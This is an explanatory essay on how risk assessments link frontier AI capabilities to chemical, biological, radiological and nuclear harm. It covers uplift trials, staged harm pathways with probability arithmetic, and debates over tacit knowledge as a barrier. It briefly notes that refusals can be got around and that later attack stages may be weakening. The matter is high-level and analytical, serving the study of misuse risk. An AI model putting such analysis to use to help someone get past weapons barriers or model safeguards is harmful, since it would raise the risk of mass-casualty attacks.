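# How CBRN risk assessments connect AI capability to actors, barriers and harm

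## Why a capable model is not the same as a measured risk

CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by how they cause harm. Chemical weapons injure people with toxic substances, biological weapons with living organisms or the toxins they produce, radiological weapons with radiation or contamination, and nuclear weapons with the energy of fission or fusion. Such attacks have been rare. A CBRN risk assessment of an AI model is an attempt to estimate whether the model makes an attack more likely or worse, and by how much.

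The concern is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. A model that acts against the wishes of its developers and users is a separate problem. Much of the public evidence consists of test scores. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international group of experts, AI systems match or beat specialists on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. One model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. A figure like that doesn't measure danger, because it contains no information about attackers or attacks.

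In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) imagines a trial in which an AI system raises the share of science graduates who complete a difficult laboratory task by ten percentage points. He asks how much more likely a major epidemic would then be. That would be a large effect for a trial to find, but it would leave his question almost entirely unanswered.

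### Capability, uplift and risk

Capability is what an AI model or system can do on a task, regardless of who uses it. Testers can measure it by asking the model questions and grading its answers.

Uplift is the improvement in what a person or group can achieve with a model, compared with a baseline of the tools they would otherwise have. Measuring it therefore requires choosing both a user and a baseline. A flawless answer gives no uplift to a specialist who already knew it, and it may give little to a beginner who cannot act on it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that states may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that a modest gain could matter more in their hands because they can combine it with specialist staff and advanced facilities. The review therefore recommends reporting uplift separately for each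 kind of user. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends that evaluators specify whom their test is supposed to represent.

The choice of baseline changes what a trial can show. Gupta and colleagues compared people who had a model with people who had an ordinary search engine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared two models instead. Novices had five hours to write a plan with the help of one assigned model, either a pre-release version of Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That comparison can help Beam's developer judge whether releasing the model would add to the help that people can already get, but it cannot show how far either model lifts a beginner above a search engine. The developer concluded only that neither model gave novices material help, and noted the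 small sample and a significant outlier, which make the trial weak support for a negative finding. In biology, even a well-chosen baseline is hard to establish. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported experts' view that uncertain data, variation between settings and the role of tacit knowledge (know-how that people gain by doing) all make it hard to measure uplift rigorously.

The standard definition of risk, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) adopts, combines the probability that a harm occurs with the size of that harm. An older definition from safety engineering adds a scenario, which describes what can happen. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses these definitions to criticise current practice, arguing that capabilities are sources of risk and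 not risks themselves. A capability score is therefore an input to a risk model, which must estimate how likely harm is and how severe it would be.

The trial result is a share of graduates, but the answer to the running question has to be a number of epidemics or deaths per year. No further analysis of the trial data will turn one into the other.

### What the laboratory trial leaves out

The first gap is how many people would attempt an attack. Ten more graduates in every hundred can now do the task, but the trial did not measure how many of them, if any, would want to use that ability to hurt people. That number could also change. Someone who had dismissed an attack as hopeless might reconsider once it looked feasible, and Righetti's model allows for this by letting AI assistance raise both the share of people who make an attempt and the share who could succeed in the laboratory.

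The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that public harm usually requires a whole chain of tasks, and that a model helps with only some of them. Others may depend on physical infrastructure or a means of distribution. Existing protections, such as controls on materials, may affect the real risk far more than the model does. Police may also catch a technically competent plotter. How much a ten-point gain at one task raises the risk of harm depends on whether that task was what held people back. If something else stops nearly everyone, the gain may barely change the risk.

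Finally, the risk depends on how much harm an attack causes. An attack that goes ahead may still fail to start an epidemic, and epidemics vary enormously in how many people they kill. Righetti separately estimates the chance that an attack "takes off" and the number of deaths if it does, but a laboratory trial provides no information about either.

The trial result also may not fully carry over to a real attempt. Law, treaties and ethics often require researchers to use harmless substitute tasks, and volunteers in a supervised laboratory do not work under an attacker's conditions. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that performance on one task may be poor evidence of performance on another, even when the two look alike.

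Two assessors could accept the same trial results and still disagree widely about the risk, because they fill these gaps differently. Righetti estimates a higher yearly chance of an epidemic, with a very wide range, but has to fill the gaps with historical cases, forecasts and expert judgement, and to assume that the AI also helps with planning the attack.

### When a capability counts as dangerous

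A high score does not by itself make a capability dangerous. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno proposed calling a capability dangerous once it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Musheno applies the label "significantly dangerous" to capabilities that enable more people to cause the harm, or that make it substantially faster, larger, more reliable or easier to conceal.

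Musheno illustrates the idea with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how severe the outcome would be. The ladder represents the actor's expertise, money, equipment, materials and staff. Almost every actor already has some rungs, and a trained specialist or a state programme has many. AI can add some of the missing rungs, for instance by supplying information or diagnosing a failed experiment, but a model that helps design an experiment does not supply the materials for it. The same model can therefore make an outcome feasible for one actor while another remains far from achieving it.

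With this definition, the assessor of the 10% trial can check whether the laboratory task was a real obstacle for a specified kind of person, on a route that is coherent from beginning to end. If graduates could already do the task with a textbook, the AI's performance is impressive but changes little. The definition does not supply a measure, and it depends mostly on the words "materially" and "credible". People who agree on the wording may still disagree on whether a route with a formidable later obstacle is credible. The definition also assumes an actor who is already attempting the route, so it covers what is feasible for that actor but not how many such actors there are.

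Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, bring intention back in. They treat the likelihood of misuse as a function of the model and also of the skills, resources and intentions of the people who might misuse it, all of which are difficult to find out. Their framework takes its name from three stages of investigation:

1. **Plausibility.** Can the system serve a given malicious use at all, even once? Testers usually approach this by red-teaming, which means taking the part of an adversary and trying to make the system do it.
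2. **Performance.** How well does it serve that use, how reliably and cheaply, and is it any better than the alternatives? Benchmarks, experiments and uplift trials belong here.
3. **Observed use.** Do people actually use it that way? The evidence comes from developers' monitoring of their own services, from journalists and open-source investigators, and from databases of incidents.

The separation matters because evidence from one stage is easily mistaken for evidence from the next. A widely noticed 2023 paper described an exercise in which MIT students got worrying biological information from chatbots. The exercise established plausibility, but it did not compare the chatbots with a search engine, so Goldstein and Sastry consider it premature to draw any conclusion about risk from it. Later studies that did make a comparison had more mixed results. A negative result on a plausibility test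 is also less conclusive than it looks, because a better prompt or an additional tool may bring out an ability that the testers missed.

The 10% trial belongs to the second stage. It would be strong evidence about performance but would provide none for the third stage. Goldstein and Sastry give a historical reason not to fill that gap by guesswork. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing the source code of encryption software would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged came instead from criminals who used encryption to hide what they were doing, so the analysts were wrong about both the actor and the use.

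Observed cases may be unrepresentative because competent plotters hide. Observations can also become outdated, since a group that ignored last year's model may adopt this year's. Nobody wants to wait for a CBRN attack to gather evidence, so assessors have to judge its likelihood beforehand. This is why so much of the work goes into the other two stages.

### Who makes the assessments

AI developers do most of the testing, usually before releasing a model, to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what protections. They often decide without a full estimate of risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached a capability level of concern, although its tests had not definitively shown this. OpenAI took a similar precaution that year. Such precautions are defensible under uncertainty, but being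 unable to rule out a capability reflects the limits of the testing and does not show that attacks have become more likely.

Government bodies such as the U.S. AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) write guidance on how to assess misuse, and governments can study sensitive threats in classified settings. Independent researchers also try to inform policy by testing models or, as Righetti did, building risk models that connect test results to harm. Goldstein and Sastry note that a company's own staff may know best how to draw out a model's abilities, but may also have an incentive to play down what they find if they believe the company wants to release the model. Outsiders have less of that incentive but also less access. SecureBio, which evaluates models for biological risks, complains in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that access varies between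 developers, that companies often set the scope of the testing, and that nothing obliges them to act on the findings.

These efforts share no common method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is, even though laws and international commitments now call for such assessments.

### Risk before and after safeguards

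Any risk estimate also depends on whether the assessor counts the model's safeguards, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it and restricting who may use it. Righetti's main estimates are "pre-mitigation", meaning they describe what might happen if an AI system had certain abilities and nobody added protections in response. Gupta and colleagues likewise tested a model before its release and used the results to decide on protections, so their findings do not describe what customers would later use.

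Developers have good reason to test a model without safeguards, because the result shows how much the safeguards have to achieve and what is at stake if they fail or someone steals the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to decide how to deploy a model based on its residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Estimating residual risk takes separate evidence, because a safeguard that deters a casual user may not stop a patient one. The institute also suggests leaving a margin of safety for what attackers will learn after release. Safeguards reduce the risk from some actors more than others, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* singles out insiders, whose position lets them bypass verification and monitoring. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy beyond the developer's oversight,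 so the residual risk may be close to the risk without safeguards.

Assessments err in both directions when they confuse what a model can do without safeguards with what people can get from it when safeguards are in place. Quoting a figure for the unprotected model as the danger to the public overstates the danger if the safeguards work. Treating a chatbot's refusal as proof that the model lacks the ability understates what a person could get from it by going around the refusal. Society's other defences, such as policing and controls on materials, existed before the model, so a sound estimate includes them whether or not it counts the model's safeguards.

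### What secrecy does to outside checking

Public accounts of these risks stay general because describing a pathway to an attack in detail could help an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists further constraints. Researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish what they find, may inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Relevant data is often classified, particularly when it concerns states. Developers report their results in varying detail and sometimes withhold them entirely.

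An outsider can therefore check whether the steps of a published assessment follow from one another, but often can't check whether the inputs are right. If a developer reports that its model gave novices no material help but withholds the task and the marking scheme, nobody else can judge whether the task was too easy, too hard or irrelevant. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which gives different readers different levels of detail. The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly suggests that developers might share the most sensitive material only with national security authorities. A few qualified reviewers could then check the inputs, but everyone else would have to trust the reviewers' conclusions.

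## Harm pathways: dividing an attack into stages

A harm pathway is the sequence of stages by which an intention leads to harm. Assessors can publish this outline even when they cannot publish the details of an attack. It shows where a task like the one in Righetti's imagined trial belongs, and how much else an attacker would have to get right. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a pathway with three terms from safety engineering: a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence. For CBRN misuse, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a harmful agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

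That outline is too coarse to support an estimate, because nearly everything that might stop an attacker lies between the hazard and the event. Assessors therefore divide the path from hazard to event into stages. They have to specify the attacker before they can say how hard any stage is.

### Fixing a scenario

A risk scenario is a harm pathway that specifies a type of actor, target and threat. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on these three choices and calls the type of threat the "vector". Without these choices, a question such as "how likely is this stage to succeed?" has no answer, because a state laboratory and a lone beginner would have quite different chances.

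Murray and colleagues developed their method on cyberattacks, where existing lists of actors, targets and vectors gave 560 combinations. They removed implausible combinations, favoured kinds of attack that have been common in the past, and included cases where AI might make attackers more capable, let them attack more often or make new kinds of attack possible. They acknowledge that this selection is biased towards familiar attacks, but consider this acceptable for a forecast covering the next twelve months. In biology there are too few past attacks to guide the selection, so it depends more on judgement.

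*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to biological threats. It keeps the target constant (a civilian population) and varies the actor, from a novice with basic scientific training to a state programme, and the threat, from known to novel. The researchers chose the combinations to match the wording of AI companies' safety policies, so the scenarios are useful for comparing companies but don't show which attacks are most likely.

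Righetti uses a much narrower scenario, in which one person or a group of at most five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. This excludes state programmes, larger groups and diseases that do not spread between people, so he suggests reading his estimate as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk. The narrow definition makes it clear what experts are disagreeing about, but it leaves most of the field uncovered.

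### Where to draw the lines between stages

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) divides a biological attack into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Later work builds on this division more often than any other. Biosecurity specialists wrote one research task for each stage, and 100 biology experts and students attempted all five tasks. Half of the participants had help from GPT-4. The trial tested access to information and did not test whether anyone could physically build a biological threat. OpenAI pointed out that information alone is not enough to create one.

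The scores describe five separate pieces of research rather than one person's progress along a single pathway, so they are not the odds of getting through an attack. The designers based each task on a different process and a different agent to avoid teaching participants anything dangerous. Participants also took the tasks in random order, and someone who did badly on one still went on to the next.

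Anterola and colleagues keep ideation, acquisition and formulation. They replace magnification with enhancement, rename release as delivery, and add a sixth stage, evasion. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, uses a division that starts earlier, with malicious intention, and ends with deliberate release. There is no single correct list, but an assessor has to use the same one throughout. If the first stage is forming an intention, many people enter the pathway and most of them drop out early. Starting at planning instead reduces the number who enter and raises the share who get further, so combining a count of people from one division with a chance of success from another would give a meaningless result.

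Murray and colleagues offer some rules for dividing a pathway. They split a stage until an expert could reasonably estimate each part. They leave out steps that would help an attacker but are not necessary, and steps that could fail only in ways an earlier step already covers. Including either kind of step makes success look less likely than it is, because each additional stage adds another chance to fail. The six-stage division may include both kinds. Enhancement is not obviously necessary in the scenarios that involve a known threat, and the same safeguard appears under both acquisition and evasion.

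When experts estimate narrow steps of an attack, each may picture a different version of it, and their combined estimates may not describe any coherent attack. An expert who judges a broader stage can allow for possibilities that nobody has written down. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a stage when there is evidence about how often it succeeds but not about what happens inside it.

### The arithmetic of a chain

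If an attacker has to pass every stage, the chance of completing the pathway is the product of the chances at each one:

$$P_{\text{success}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

Here $k$ is the number of stages and $p_i$ is the probability of passing stage $i$, given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones. Because each probability is conditional on earlier success, the formula is exact by the chain rule of probability. If the probabilities were unconditional, the formula would be correct only if success at one stage did not affect the chance of success at another.

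Suppose an attack has four stages, with invented success probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The overall chance of success is their product, 0.0045. If AI help raises the first stage's probability by ten percentage points, from 0.9 to 1, the overall chance rises by about 11%, to 0.005. If AI help instead raises the third stage's probability by the same amount, from 0.1 to 0.2, the overall chance doubles to 0.009.

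Some stages offer more than one way through. If $q_1$ to $q_m$ are the chances of success for each of $m$ ways, the chance of passing the stage is one minus the chance that all of them fail:

$$p_{\text{stage}} = 1 - (1 - q_1)(1 - q_2)\cdots(1 - q_m)$$

Engineers call a set of stages that must all succeed an AND gate, and a set of alternatives where one success is enough an OR gate. The OR formula applies when the attacker can try every alternative and failing at one does not make failure at another more likely. Murray and colleagues add a "CHOICE" gate for cases where trying one alternative rules out the others, for instance because a second attempt would expose the attacker. The attacker's chance of success is then only that of the alternative they chose.

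### The weakest-link argument

The product formula supports a common reason for thinking that AI adds little to the danger. The argument runs as follows:

1. An attacker has to pass every stage.
2. AI models help mainly with information, and so mainly with the stages where missing information is the obstacle.
3. At other stages the obstacle is something else, such as practical skill or materials, and the chance of passing them stays low.
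4. The overall chance cannot be higher than the chance at the hardest stage, so success stays rare.

MITRE (2024), a US research organisation that advises the government, stated the third premise when it predicted that a lack of tacit knowledge, resources and equipment would hinder most of those who attempt AI-enabled biotechnology work. Anterola and colleagues think the information AI provides helps mostly with ideation and part of enhancement, and that acquisition, formulation and delivery are limited mainly by physical obstacles or practical skill.

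The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But the difficulty of the later stages does not support the stronger conclusion, which people often draw, that AI makes little difference to the risk. The overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage, so multiplying any one of them by ten multiplies the total by ten, however small the others are. The improvement in the example was small because the first stage started at 0.9 and had little room to rise. Had it started at 0.1, the overall chance would have been 0.0005, and making the stage certain would have raised it to 0.005, which is still low but ten times as high.

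The stronger conclusion therefore depends on the informational stages already being close to their maximum success rate. Murray and colleagues use the same reasoning in their cyber work and do not estimate AI's effect on any step that already succeeds more than 85% of the time. Even perfect help at such a step could raise the attack's overall chance of success by less than a fifth of its current value.

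How much AI could add at the informational stages of a biological pathway depends on whether the baseline is existing models or no models. Anterola and colleagues report that leading models have saturated the written tests relevant to ideation, scoring so well that the tests can no longer distinguish between them. This suggests a new model would add little at ideation to what people can already get from existing ones. It doesn't show how well people did at that stage before they had any such model, and if they did poorly, AI may already have raised the overall chance of success a good deal. OpenAI's trial found only small gains that were not statistically significant, a result equally consistent with a high starting point and with a model too weak to help. Scores on tests relevant to enhancement still had room to rise when Anterola and colleagues wrote, so there is less reason to think a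 new model would add little beyond existing ones at that stage.

### Other ways through a stage

Anterola and colleagues argue that acquisition and delivery can each succeed in more than one way, and that treating either as a single obstacle understates the attacker's chances. In the invented example, suppose the 0.1 at the third stage is the chance of success by one method, and a second method is equally difficult. The OR formula then gives a chance of 0.19 for the stage, and the overall chance almost doubles, from 0.0045 to 0.00855. AI that only supplies information could still matter here, by telling the attacker about the second method. This may make a stage easier even when its main obstacle is physical and hasn't changed.

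This objection is weaker if the experts estimated the odds for the stage as a whole, because they may already have allowed for the alternatives, in which case adding an OR gate would count them twice. It is also weaker if attackers fail because they lack a skill that both alternatives require. A second alternative then doesn't improve their odds, and the stage's probability stays at 0.1. Anterola and colleagues do not settle how many real alternatives there are, and they suspect that the number varies with the type of actor.

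### Skills that carry across stages

Attackers who manage one difficult stage are probably better than average at the next. Suppose one attacker in ten has a skill that guarantees success at both the third and fourth stages of the example, while the other nine would fail at both. Each of these two stages still has a success rate of 0.1 across all attackers. But everyone who passes the third stage also passes the fourth, so the overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.045, which is ten times the original figure.

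The product formula is still correct in this case, because the probability of success at the fourth stage, given success at the third, is 1. The error would come from using success rates measured separately for each stage, as a trial like OpenAI's would supply. Experts can make a similar mistake when they judge how a novice would do at a late stage. They should picture one of the few novices who got that far, but may well picture a typical one.

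Two methods reduce the problem. Anterola and colleagues estimate each stage for one class of actor at a time, so they do not average beginners with specialists. Murray and colleagues describe modelling the attacker's skill as a shared cause that affects several stages. Neither method removes the problem entirely, because people within one class still differ, and Anterola and colleagues concede that experts' estimates may not capture the connection between stages.

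When several stages of an attack require the same skill, the weakest-link argument is less reassuring about the few attackers who have that skill, but most of the others are less likely to succeed than average. The argument still holds for those others unless AI can supply the skill.

### Help at several stages at once

If AI doubles the chance of success at both the third and fourth stages of the example, the overall chance becomes 0.018, four times what it was. Alternative ways through a stage and skills that more than one stage requires affect how an assessor should do the calculation. This objection is more fundamental because, if it is correct, the premise that AI doesn't affect the hard stages is false.

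Many of the experts Righetti interviewed compared the obstacles to an attack to slices of Swiss cheese, each of which stops some attackers and lets others through. They did not think that any single obstacle blocks every attempt at present, or that removing one would make every attempt succeed. Removing one obstacle matters less when the others are strong, and the effects can multiply when several are removed. Righetti therefore estimates the risk for combinations of AI abilities, such as helping with both laboratory work and planning.

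Anterola and colleagues see signs that AI is starting to reach the harder stages. They point to specialised biological design software and laboratory automation, which might turn some practical obstacles into informational ones. Each study they cite demonstrates a capability or a piece of automation, but none demonstrates a complete attack. They conclude that the later obstacles still hold but are weakening, and that the weakest-link argument is a "monitored, time-limited assumption". However, the monitoring is incomplete because none of the tests they reviewed specifically measures the delivery stage.

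The argument therefore holds for a given kind of actor at a given time, as long as at least one unavoidable stage remains very hard for that actor even with AI help. An assessor has to show that such a stage exists, not just that an attack has many stages, because someone who lacked only information might be able to complete every stage once a model supplied it.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear threats

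Neither formula is specific to biology. Murray and colleagues expect their method to work for all CBRN threats because each involves an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm, although they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Chin also groups the four kinds of threat together, as cases where a person deliberately misuses a capable model and harm follows by a direct, linear route. Chin contrasts these with non-linear risks, such as a minor disruption that spreads through a tightly connected supply chain until the whole system fails. The linear description fits the steps up to the release of a harmful agent, but it fits less well after that if the agent is contagious, because each infection can cause others.

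The stage lists are harder to transfer to other kinds of threat. OpenAI's list, Anterola and colleagues' list and Chin's detailed pathway all describe biological threats. Anterola and colleagues try to match company policies, some of which also cover chemical weapons, but their six stages do not model chemical weapons separately. Chemical, radiological and nuclear pathways each need their own stages and estimates. The hardest stage may come at a different point, and AI may be able to help with it more or less, so a reassuring result for one kind of threat is not evidence about another. The National Academies' 2008 report *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* suggests that analysts could build a separate model for each type of threat and compare the results by their consequences.

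In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) used one plausible set of inputs to calculate a 29% chance of an attack within a decade. At the time, informed observers' estimates for an attack on a major city ranged from 1% to 50%. No nuclear terrorist attack followed, but this is only weak evidence against the 29% figure, since an event with that probability usually doesn't happen. Bunn meant the model to make assumptions explicit and to compare policies, and did not expect it to remove the uncertainty. A staged model of AI misuse can serve the same purposes even when nobody trusts its final number.

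### Attackers who adapt, give up or change their aim

A single chain describes an attacker who follows a fixed plan until it succeeds or fails. The National Academies committee criticised a US government assessment for treating terrorists' decisions as random events, when real terrorists respond to the defences they see and choose targets that suit their aims. Ignoring these responses can overstate the value of a defence. Suppose an attacker can attempt only one of two equally difficult routes through a stage. In a model that fixes the attacker's choice, blocking the chosen route reduces the chance of success to zero. A real attacker may switch to the other route, leaving the chance of success unchanged.

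The committee's alternative was a decision tree, in which the attacker picks the option expected to cause the most damage and chance determines only what the attacker does not control. This accounts for attackers adapting, but it may overestimate their competence, since a real attacker may misjudge the options or have goals other than maximum damage. The committee described a related model, in which the defender prepares for the worst possible attack, as very conservative.

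The probability assigned to a stage combines several kinds of failure, including technical failure, arrest and loss of interest, and AI might affect each of them differently. For example, a model that helps someone diagnose a mistake could keep them going when they would otherwise have stopped. Attackers may also try a stage more than once. If each try has an independent 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds is about 0.27, although each try takes time and money and brings another risk of discovery. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate the number of attempts per attacker separately from the chance that an attempt succeeds. They do not model the link between the two, or the likelihood that better odds would attract more attackers.

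If an attacker abandons one weapon for another, the attempt counts as a failure in the chain, even if the attacker goes on to kill people by other means. Harm can also occur without the planned release, such as through accidents or threats made to coerce a government. Righetti includes both in his wider list of biological scenarios, but not in the scenario he models. Assessors can model these outcomes as separate scenarios, but if they add the results together, they have to avoid counting the same attacker more than once.

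## Barriers: information, practical skill, materials and organisation

An actor's chance of passing a stage depends on the barriers there. A barrier is anything that stops or slows the actor, such as missing knowledge, skill or materials, or the need for secrecy. A stage can have several barriers, some of which may also affect other stages. Assessors need to identify the kind of barrier because AI affects some kinds more than others.

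Published accounts sort barriers in different ways, but most of what they list falls under five headings:

- Information is what an actor can learn by reading, for example from papers, instructions and databases.
- Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to pass on in writing.
- Materials and equipment include ingredients, instruments, premises and the money to pay for them.
- Organisation and secrecy cover the work of combining several people's skills, managing the project and keeping it hidden.
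- Institutional controls are obstacles that governments and companies create deliberately, such as export controls, inspections and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

Assessors have tended to focus on the barriers that are easiest to observe. *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (Vogel, 2013) argues that US intelligence work on biological weapons focused on written knowledge and materials and neglected know-how, troubleshooting and local working conditions. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) studied past weapons programmes and found that success also depended on how a programme organised and managed its work. Small state and terrorist programmes faced the same constraints as the large American and Soviet ones. Secrecy added to these difficulties by restricting how knowledge spread among the people who needed it.

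The five kinds interact, so an assessor cannot simply count them. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that an export control withholds equipment and also forces a covert programme to combine items from different sources that may not work together. This creates technical and organisational problems and exposes gaps in the staff's knowledge. Treating the control and these problems as separate barriers would count some of the same difficulty twice.

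### Why the mix differs between weapons

A nuclear weapons programme needs information, skill, materials and organisation, all on a large scale. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a partial list of prerequisites that includes weapons-usable material, processing plants, several kinds of specialist, money, a place to test, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project. An AI model that explains physics well does not provide most of these.

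Designing nuclear weapons also takes know-how. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, initially thought that producing the material would be the hard part and that designing the weapon would be easy. But Los Alamos, the design laboratory, ended up needing several thousand staff, as the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi wrote in The Independent. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and rebuilding them would partly mean inventing them again.

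Materials are a less distinctive barrier for chemical and biological weapons. Vogel quotes James Clapper, then US Director of National Intelligence, who told the Senate in 2013 that the relevant materials and technologies almost always have legitimate uses too and move easily through the global economy. Controls therefore have to pick out a few harmful uses from many legitimate ones.

Contamination is usually a more serious problem in biology than in chemistry. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, that a trace of contamination is usually negligible in chemistry, but an unwanted organism multiplies. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, both the American and the Soviet biological programmes sometimes had contamination problems that they could not overcome. Practical skill therefore has a larger role in biological assessments than in chemical ones.

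A radiological weapon does not involve a nuclear explosion, so the design skills that Los Alamos had to develop are less relevant to it. An assessment should therefore give more weight to control over radioactive material. The dispute over tacit knowledge and AI is mainly about biology.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how, and hearing an explanation would not be enough to teach someone else. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) draw on the sociologist Harry Collins to distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done so. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill acquired through practice. Collective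 or communal tacit knowledge arises when experts from different fields work together, and is more than the sum of what each of them knows.

Vogel gives the example of virologists in New York who made a virus from synthetic components in 2002. Their published account raised fears that anyone could repeat the experiment. But one preparation had held the team up until they learned to judge, from its look and other cues, when it was ready to use. People without this skill failed to reproduce the experiment, even with the written protocol and free access to materials. Vogel reports that even specialists in that virus found the skill hard to acquire.

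Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a similar problem on an industrial scale. A Soviet institute designed a biological weapon and sent samples and extensive instructions to a production plant in Kazakhstan. The plant took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until some of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions then took three years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

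These cases are good evidence that even trained people can fail when they have instructions. They are weaker evidence about how often a small group would fail, because the Soviet plant was trying to manufacture a military weapon and a less ambitious project might need less know-how.

### From know-how to an argument about AI

The studies support an argument that recurs in assessments of AI:

1. Making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge.
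2. Text conveys tacit knowledge poorly.
3. AI models help mainly by producing text.
4. AI models therefore leave the barrier largely in place.

This argument often supplies the hard stage that the weakest-link argument needs. Critics have attacked both of its first two premises.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, a SecureBio essay, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) accept that some expert judgement takes years to develop and is a genuine barrier for a novice. But they argue that "tacit knowledge" also covers routine laboratory skills that people can learn in weeks, often from freely available training material. Treating both as a single barrier makes it look harder to pass than it is. An assessor should ask which skills a dangerous outcome depends on, and they argue that the hardest ones may not be among them.

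Jia and colleagues argue that ordinary skills are within reach. They cite the 131,500 biology and biomedical degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022, and iGEM, an annual competition in which about 7,500 students engineer biological systems. Jefferson and colleagues had earlier used the same competition to argue the opposite. They noted that iGEM teams usually get considerable guidance from senior academics and that students with biological training do most of the laboratory work. One student from another discipline gave up laboratory work after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics.

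Both readings of iGEM can be right. Students can acquire basic competence quickly when they have teachers, equipment and teammates, but this is weak evidence of what somebody could learn alone and in secret. However, a person with harmful aims may already have learned these skills in an ordinary degree course, and would then have largely overcome the barrier before using any AI.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, also rejects the first premise. Its main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no formal scientific training but taught himself to make explosives. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, Brent and McKelvey consider what he did more complex than handling animal viruses in a laboratory.

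The case shows that a determined person can complete a difficult technical project without an apprenticeship. It doesn't show how often such people succeed, because it leaves out those who tried and failed. It also concerns chemistry, where Olvera's point about contamination has less force. The man's notes record repeated troubleshooting and choices that depended on circumstances, so he seems to have acquired know-how through practice rather than managed without it. The case therefore counts more against the claim that know-how requires a mentor than against the first premise.

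### Whether words can carry it

Most of the dispute over the second premise is about whether tacit knowledge can be written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define it as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". An AI model might write down knowledge that people haven't yet recorded, but a better model won't help with knowledge that can't be put into words.

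Brent and McKelvey think that much more tacit knowledge can be put into words than assessors assume. They divide it into separate capabilities and argue that a model can give explicit guidance on each. They tested this in dialogues with three models from 2024 and report that all three gave accurate guidance through a demanding virology task. They conclude that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier, together with inadequate tests, may create a false sense of security.

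Brent and McKelvey's test case involved the same virus as the experiment Vogel described, though not necessarily the same laboratory method. Vogel's evidence that people with written instructions failed is compatible with Brent and McKelvey's finding that models' instructions were accurate. A model has an advantage over a printed protocol because it can answer questions and respond to a reported failure. But accurate answers do not show that a person following them would succeed in the laboratory.

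Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that analysts dismiss the problem of tacit knowledge by defining it narrowly, as a set of tips that someone could write out. Some of a scientist's knowledge is unconscious and passes from teacher to learner as they work side by side, without either noticing. She adds that a beginner cannot tell when an AI model's advice is wrong, and that even flawless instructions do not give the beginner manual skill or the expertise to adjust for local conditions.

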